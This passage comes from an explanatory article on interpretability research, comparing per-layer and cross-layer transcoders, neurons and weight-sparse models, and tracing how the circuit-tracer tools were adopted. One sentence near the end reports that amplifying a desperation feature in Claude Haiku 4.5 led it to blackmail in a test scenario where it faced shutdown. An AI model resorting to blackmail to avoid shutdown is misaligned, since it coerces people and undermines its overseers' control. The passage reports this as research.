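Shabalin and Piotrowski then found that in Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's was only about 0.3. Neuron features alone reached the same similarity, and all the other features together reached about 0.05. The other features were also less reproducible. When the researchers trained two transcoders with about 32,000 features each from different random starting points, about 30% of the features had a close counterpart in the other run, and most of these were neuron features. With a million features each, only about 2% had a close counterpart.

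Olah would partly expect a low score, since a good transcoder should not copy every small effect. But keeping only the layer's most active neurons did as well as or better than the transcoder across late layers, so the transcoder could have scored higher. With an extra linear map trained on their output, these neurons also matched the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the layer's output less accurately.

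Neurons are not a full substitute for transcoder features, though. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. For 76% of 1,500 phrases, the passage that most activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase, compared with close to zero for neurons. Neurons were also harder to interpret when only weakly active. As a compromise, the researchers suggested starting each feature at a neuron's direction before training. This raised the share of features that read roughly the same direction as a neuron from 11% to 92%.

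The more favourable test used a model whose mechanism was known. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on TinyStories, with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer active at a time. These neurons are mostly easy to interpret, so they can serve as ground truth. They then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer and measured how closely the learned directions matched the directions the neurons write.

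| | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity to the true directions | 0.465 | 0.709 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.038 | 0.010 |

The transcoder also did better when the researchers changed the number of active features or how they were chosen. They argued that an SAE can learn any directions that reconstruct the output well, while a transcoder also has to predict when each direction is needed.

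These results conflict less than they seem to. In the sparse model, the neurons are the units of the computation, and the transcoder recovers them fairly well. In ordinary models, too, transcoders match the layer best where they copy its neurons. It is still unclear what the remaining features correspond to. Korznikov and colleagues can't answer this with a model that has no polysemantic neurons, and even in that model the match fell well short of 1.

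A third test shows how far a transcoder can drift when researchers train it only to get the model's final output right. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders this way for all four MLP layers of a small language model. During training, some received the original model's activations as input, and others received activations distorted by earlier transcoders. The team then tested each kind on both types of input. The table shows how much the model's loss rose with per-layer transcoders.

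| Inputs in training | Tested on original inputs | Tested on distorted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Distorted | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |

The transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors, and so had the CLTs. If the transcoders had learned only what each layer does, the change of inputs would matter much less. This is a warning about the training method more than about the transcoders in earlier sections, because the fellows and Anthropic both trained theirs to match the output of the MLP layers themselves.

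Bushnaq and colleagues, who work at Goodfire and MATS, were presenting a rival method. It splits the model's own weights into pieces that add up to the original, which leaves less room for mechanisms the model doesn't have. Its loss rose by about 0.3 to 0.4 under every condition. But conventionally trained transcoders did better when the team trained each method five times and measured how similar the learned directions were from run to run. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.81, CLTs 0.61 and the new method about 0.5. The per-layer score does not contradict Shabalin and Piotrowski, who used far larger transcoders and counted a feature as reproduced only if both of its directions matched.

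### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

Olah's reassurance that a transcoder replaces the model one step at a time applies less well to CLTs, whose features can write to layers far ahead. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, showed what can go wrong. They built a two-layer network by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR means that exactly one of the two is +1. The first layer has four neurons, such as ReLU(a − b − 1), which together detect whether each pair differs. The second layer has one neuron, which adds up their outputs and subtracts 1. If both pairs differ, it gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one does, it gives 0.

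A CLT reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but its second-layer features were never active. Four first-layer features each detected one of the four inputs whose answer is "true" and wrote the answer directly to the second layer's output. A researcher reading this CLT would see a lookup table, although the network calculates the answer in two steps. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same data learned the second step.

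Lange and colleagues blamed the sparsity penalty, which increases only a little when a feature writes to an extra layer but much more when a new feature is used in a later layer. They found signs of the same shortcut in real models. In GPT-2 small, their CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the output came from the first two layers, while the contribution from per-layer transcoders built up steadily across layers.

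The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations of the same behaviour. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph contains a general feature group for lists of present-tense verbs, which works together with features for forms of "sell". The CLT graph has no such group and suggests pure memorisation. When the researchers pushed the verb features in the opposite direction, the model predicted "selling", and the same intervention changed verb forms in an invented licence. So the model seems to have a general mechanism that the CLT missed. That does not prove the model normally relies on it here, and Lange and colleagues acknowledged that the CLT's explanation could be right. In the abstract of the version listed by ICML, they call their evidence from language models preliminary.

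One reader of the forum post by Lange's team cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on new kinds of input, and asked for a test of the toy network on such inputs. The team replied that two methods of multiplication can always give the same answers and still be different methods. Another reader thought the licence example might show only that one CLT had missed a feature. The team answered that the penalty makes CLTs more likely to miss features of this kind.

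A third reader had tried the team's preferred remedy, penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to, on CLTs for Qwen 3 models. It made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. The explanation may be wrong, or extra layers may still add little to the penalty even when counted separately, because Anthropic's penalty also levels off for strong features.

The pattern was milder in a larger CLT. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained one for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, with 360 active features per token that the CLT could distribute freely among the layers. The third layer received 13.8 of them on average, more than its difficulty would suggest, and the last layer only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attributed the early surplus to the same ease of writing to later layers. But the sixteenth layer had the most active features, 14.4, so most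 of the computation had not moved into the first layers. The CLT left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. When every layer had the same number of active features, the unexplained share was above 40% in the hardest middle layers.

CLTs carry this risk without always being much more accurate. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compared the two designs in an image-recognition model and found very similar accuracy. Both stayed close to the original model when they replaced only late layers, but got worse when they replaced every layer for every part of the image. Anthropic had found a clear advantage for CLTs with equal numbers of features, but it tested language models and used a different training method.

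### Training sparse models from the start

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI objected to the whole approach of replacing parts of a finished model. They wrote that existing methods produce readable circuits by "abstracting away complex computations that are only partially understood". A circuit may then reflect a researcher's choice of abstraction as well as the model's mechanism. For example, a transcoder feature stands in for the combined effect of many neurons that nobody has explained.

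Their alternative is to train a model simple enough to read directly. They forced most of the weights to zero during training, leaving about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks in Python code. At the same performance, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models.

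One circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in the model they studied and in ordinary models of similar ability. Lange's first critic had asked for this kind of evidence, a successful prediction about new inputs.

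*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the work to single weights. It explains a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models one by one, but not of those in Pythia-70M, an ordinary model.

But sparse models are so inefficient to train and run that Gao and colleagues thought such models were unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Transcoders, by contrast, work on existing models.

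Gao and colleagues tried to explain existing models by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. Their results were preliminary. Each bridge is a kind of SAE, and the sparse model is again a replacement for the original, so researchers would still have to check that the two compute their answers the same way.

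## Which version other researchers took up

Outside researchers have often combined the two groups' work by using per-layer transcoders, the kind the fellows evaluated, to draw attribution graphs with the method Anthropic published in 2025. Cross-layer transcoders are also available, but mostly for small models.

### From GPT-2 to Gemma

In April 2024 the fellows released their twelve GPT-2 transcoders along with code for training them and tracing circuits. Anyone can now browse the features on Neuronpedia, a website that shows what each feature responds to. The site's page for these transcoders lists Dunefsky and Chlenski.

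Four months later, Google DeepMind, where Nanda leads the interpretability team, released a much larger collection. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) includes more than 400 SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. It also includes one set of transcoders, covering every MLP layer of the model with about 2 billion parameters, and cites the fellows' paper for the idea. Arthur Conmy trained these transcoders with help from Rajamanoharan. This uptake was not independent, because Rajamanoharan had advised the fellows during their sprint and Nanda co-wrote both papers.

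At the same sparsity, the transcoders raised the model's loss more than SAEs did, the reverse of what the fellows had found on GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues suggested that transcoders might suit newer architectures less well, or that the JumpReLU might help SAEs more than it helps transcoders. They said there could also be a coding error in their own transcoders or in the fellows' SAEs. They released the transcoders anyway, and these later became the starting point for Anthropic's public tool.

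### The circuit-tracer library

Anthropic described its circuit-tracing method in March 2025 but did not publish code for running it on other models until 29 May, when it released an open-source library called circuit-tracer. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which is separate from MATS. Ameisen and Lindsey mentored them. Hanna had also led the 2023 study of the "greater-than" task that the MATS fellows revisited.

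Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, built a version that works in a web browser. According to the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, one of its co-founders took part in the MATS extension phase during which the fellows finished their paper.

The *circuit-tracer* library lets researchers build, prune and test attribution graphs with Anthropic's procedure. A set of transcoders is often much larger than the model it describes, so the library keeps the decoder vectors on disk and loads them only when needed (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). This lets it handle models with up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open-source tools stopped at 2 billion. Gemma 2 2B fits on a GPU that Google offers for free.

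For about its first two months, Anthropic's public tool used per-layer transcoders, the same kind the fellows used. The transcoders for Gemma 2 2B came from Google DeepMind, and Hanna and Piotrowski trained their own for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, version 0.2.0 added support for CLTs in August 2025, along with public CLTs for the same two models.

Hanna and colleagues tested the library by repeating two of Anthropic's experiments on Gemma 2 2B, one with each kind of transcoder:

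- **CLT.** For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. The researchers pushed the Texas features to negative values and strengthened the California features. "Sacramento" then became the most likely answer, at 30%, and "Austin" fell to 9%.
- **Per-layer transcoders.** The model normally continues "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" in Spanish. When the researchers pushed the features for Spanish to negative values, it continued in English.

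Both experiments reproduced the main effect Anthropic had seen in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They are not a comparison of the two kinds of transcoder, because each experiment used a different prompt.

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen, Nanda and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research published a joint post on their work with attribution graphs. They reported that people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. That is substantial use for a specialised tool, but the figure doesn't show how many people made the graphs or how many graphs led to a finding. EleutherAI had written a library for attribution graphs that supported CLTs, and Goodfire had built a private version.

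The joint post also warned that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure in a model. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition show lookup features instead. The graphs may therefore describe individual prompts correctly but miss the general rule that connects them.

### Which transcoders are available

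The largest public collection of transcoders since then also came from Nanda's team. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the collection, which covers the Gemma 3 models, on 19 December 2025. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained per-layer transcoders for every layer of all five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) only for the two smallest models, at 270 million and 1 billion.

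The likely reason is the size of a CLT, which has so many decoder weights that the team had to split them across many devices. To save training time, the team built its CLTs out of per-layer transcoders. Starting from the earliest layer, it selected features and excluded later ones that seemed to duplicate them. It measured duplication by the fixed connection between the earlier feature and the later one.

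McDougall and colleagues found, as Anthropic had, that CLTs gave smaller graphs. But Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the per-layer transcoders with skip connections for attribution graphs. Unlike the CLTs, these cover every model in the family.

The Python Package Index's page for version 0.5.0 of the library, PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, lists these transcoders:

| Model | Per-layer transcoders | CLTs |
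|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | Two sets, with 426,000 and 2.5 million features |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | One set |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | – |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion parameters | – |
| GPT-OSS 20B | – | One set |

The list is incomplete. For example, the company BluelightAI has released CLTs for the two smallest Qwen 3 models, with 20,480 features per layer, and these also work with the library. Even so, per-layer transcoders cover more models than CLTs do, and much larger ones, apart from the CLTs for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

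Researchers were still using both per-layer transcoders and CLTs in 2026. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* used newly trained per-layer transcoders for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library for training CLTs and drawing graphs with them. In October, Shabalin and Piotrowski used public sets of both kinds in their comparison with neurons, and released more transcoders of their own. A team at Fudan University, where Ge's group had worked on transcoders in 2024, combined transcoders with interpretable attention units for Qwen3-1.7B. Users can see on Neuronpedia which pairs of features led one of these units to attend to a particular token.

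SAEs seem to be more common than transcoders for newer open models. The sets Neuronpedia lists for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3 are all SAEs. An SAE for a single layer is enough to detect or strengthen a concept, whereas circuit tracing needs transcoders for every layer.

### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind use now

Anthropic still uses CLTs, but as one method among several. Its interpretability site published six items between January and July 2026, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of the site's feed. Their subjects include emotion concepts, a tool for viewing attention heads, and a method that trains Claude to describe its internal state in words. In the June issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic described using SAEs to find important features in transcripts of worrying behaviour, with attribution graphs as a possible next step towards a fuller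 picture of that behaviour.

The May issue shows what CLTs can add. Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner of Anthropic studied features that look alike but affect a model differently. Two CLT features were active on "green" when the model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature connected most strongly to features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature made the model give the code for blue instead.

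They used Ameisen and colleagues' weighted version of the fixed connection to find these connections, then tested whether the connections help predict a feature's effect. They assembled ten groups of three to five similar features, with only one feature in each group that changed the model's answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means Claude always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

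| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than chance, and the connections helped modestly. Ten groups are too few to say how large the benefit is in general. In a separate test, the researchers looked at several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, and only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than just discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model resort to blackmail in a test scenario where it faced shutdown, while none of the others had this effect.

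The fellows had wanted to learn about features from connections that hold for every prompt. Anthropic did so here with its own type of transcoder and a weighting based on real text. The original goal remains open. McDougall and colleagues cited the fellows' paper and listed the search for "input independent, weights-based circuits" with single-layer transcoders as an unsolved problem.

Nanda's team has moved further away from this kind of research. When Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, it said it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", though it hoped the tools would be useful to others. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes". A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect one chosen concept in a model's activations.

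### How much of this use is due to the fellows?

The people best placed to comment on the fellows' influence all have a stake in it. MATS attracts applicants and funders more easily when its fellows' research looks important. It describes its research page as "showcasing" their contributions, but the entry for the paper by Dunefsky and colleagues contains the authors' names and the abstract, and no claim about what the paper led to. The programme's retrospective likewise measures output rather than influence, reporting that about 75% of participants in the extension phase published their results in some form.

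Nanda has an interest in the paper because he mentored the fellows and co-authored it. His team's two collections are the clearest case of others building on the paper, but he might have promoted transcoders at Google DeepMind even if the fellows had never published it.

Anthropic has the opposite incentive, to present circuit tracing as its own invention. In its May 2025 announcement, it called the technique "a new method" and credited Gemma Scope for the transcoders, but did not mention the fellows. Ameisen and colleagues' acknowledgement that their graphs use essentially the fellows' logic is more convincing because it goes against that incentive. None of these statements addresses what would have happened without the fellows' paper.

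Citations can't settle this either, partly because they often simplify who did what. McDougall and colleagues credit the fellows' paper with skip transcoders, which Paulo and colleagues proposed in 2025. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* gives the fellows too little credit. It describes attribution graphs as Anthropic's method, which Hanna and co-authors later adapted for per-layer transcoders, but the fellows had already built graphs from per-layer transcoders in 2024.

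Downloads are even harder to interpret. One person or an automated script can download the same files many times, and circuit-tracer includes work that derives from both groups. The popularity of per-layer transcoders doesn't show that researchers preferred the fellows' version either. Anthropic had described the same design in January 2024, and because it needs less compute, it would have appealed to other researchers regardless of who published the first evaluation.

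Even perfect counts of what people used would not show what they would have done without the fellows' paper. The paper's most direct influence was on the Gemma 2 transcoders, and through them on the first version of circuit-tracer. Without the paper, Conmy might not have trained that set. But Hanna and Piotrowski trained their own transcoders for Llama, so they could probably have done the same for Gemma 2 with extra time and computing power. Ge's group had also published a similar method by then, and Anthropic had its own. The fellows' paper may therefore have made the public tools available sooner without being necessary for them. An account from Conmy or Hanna of why they chose per-layer transcoders would be better evidence than any citation count.
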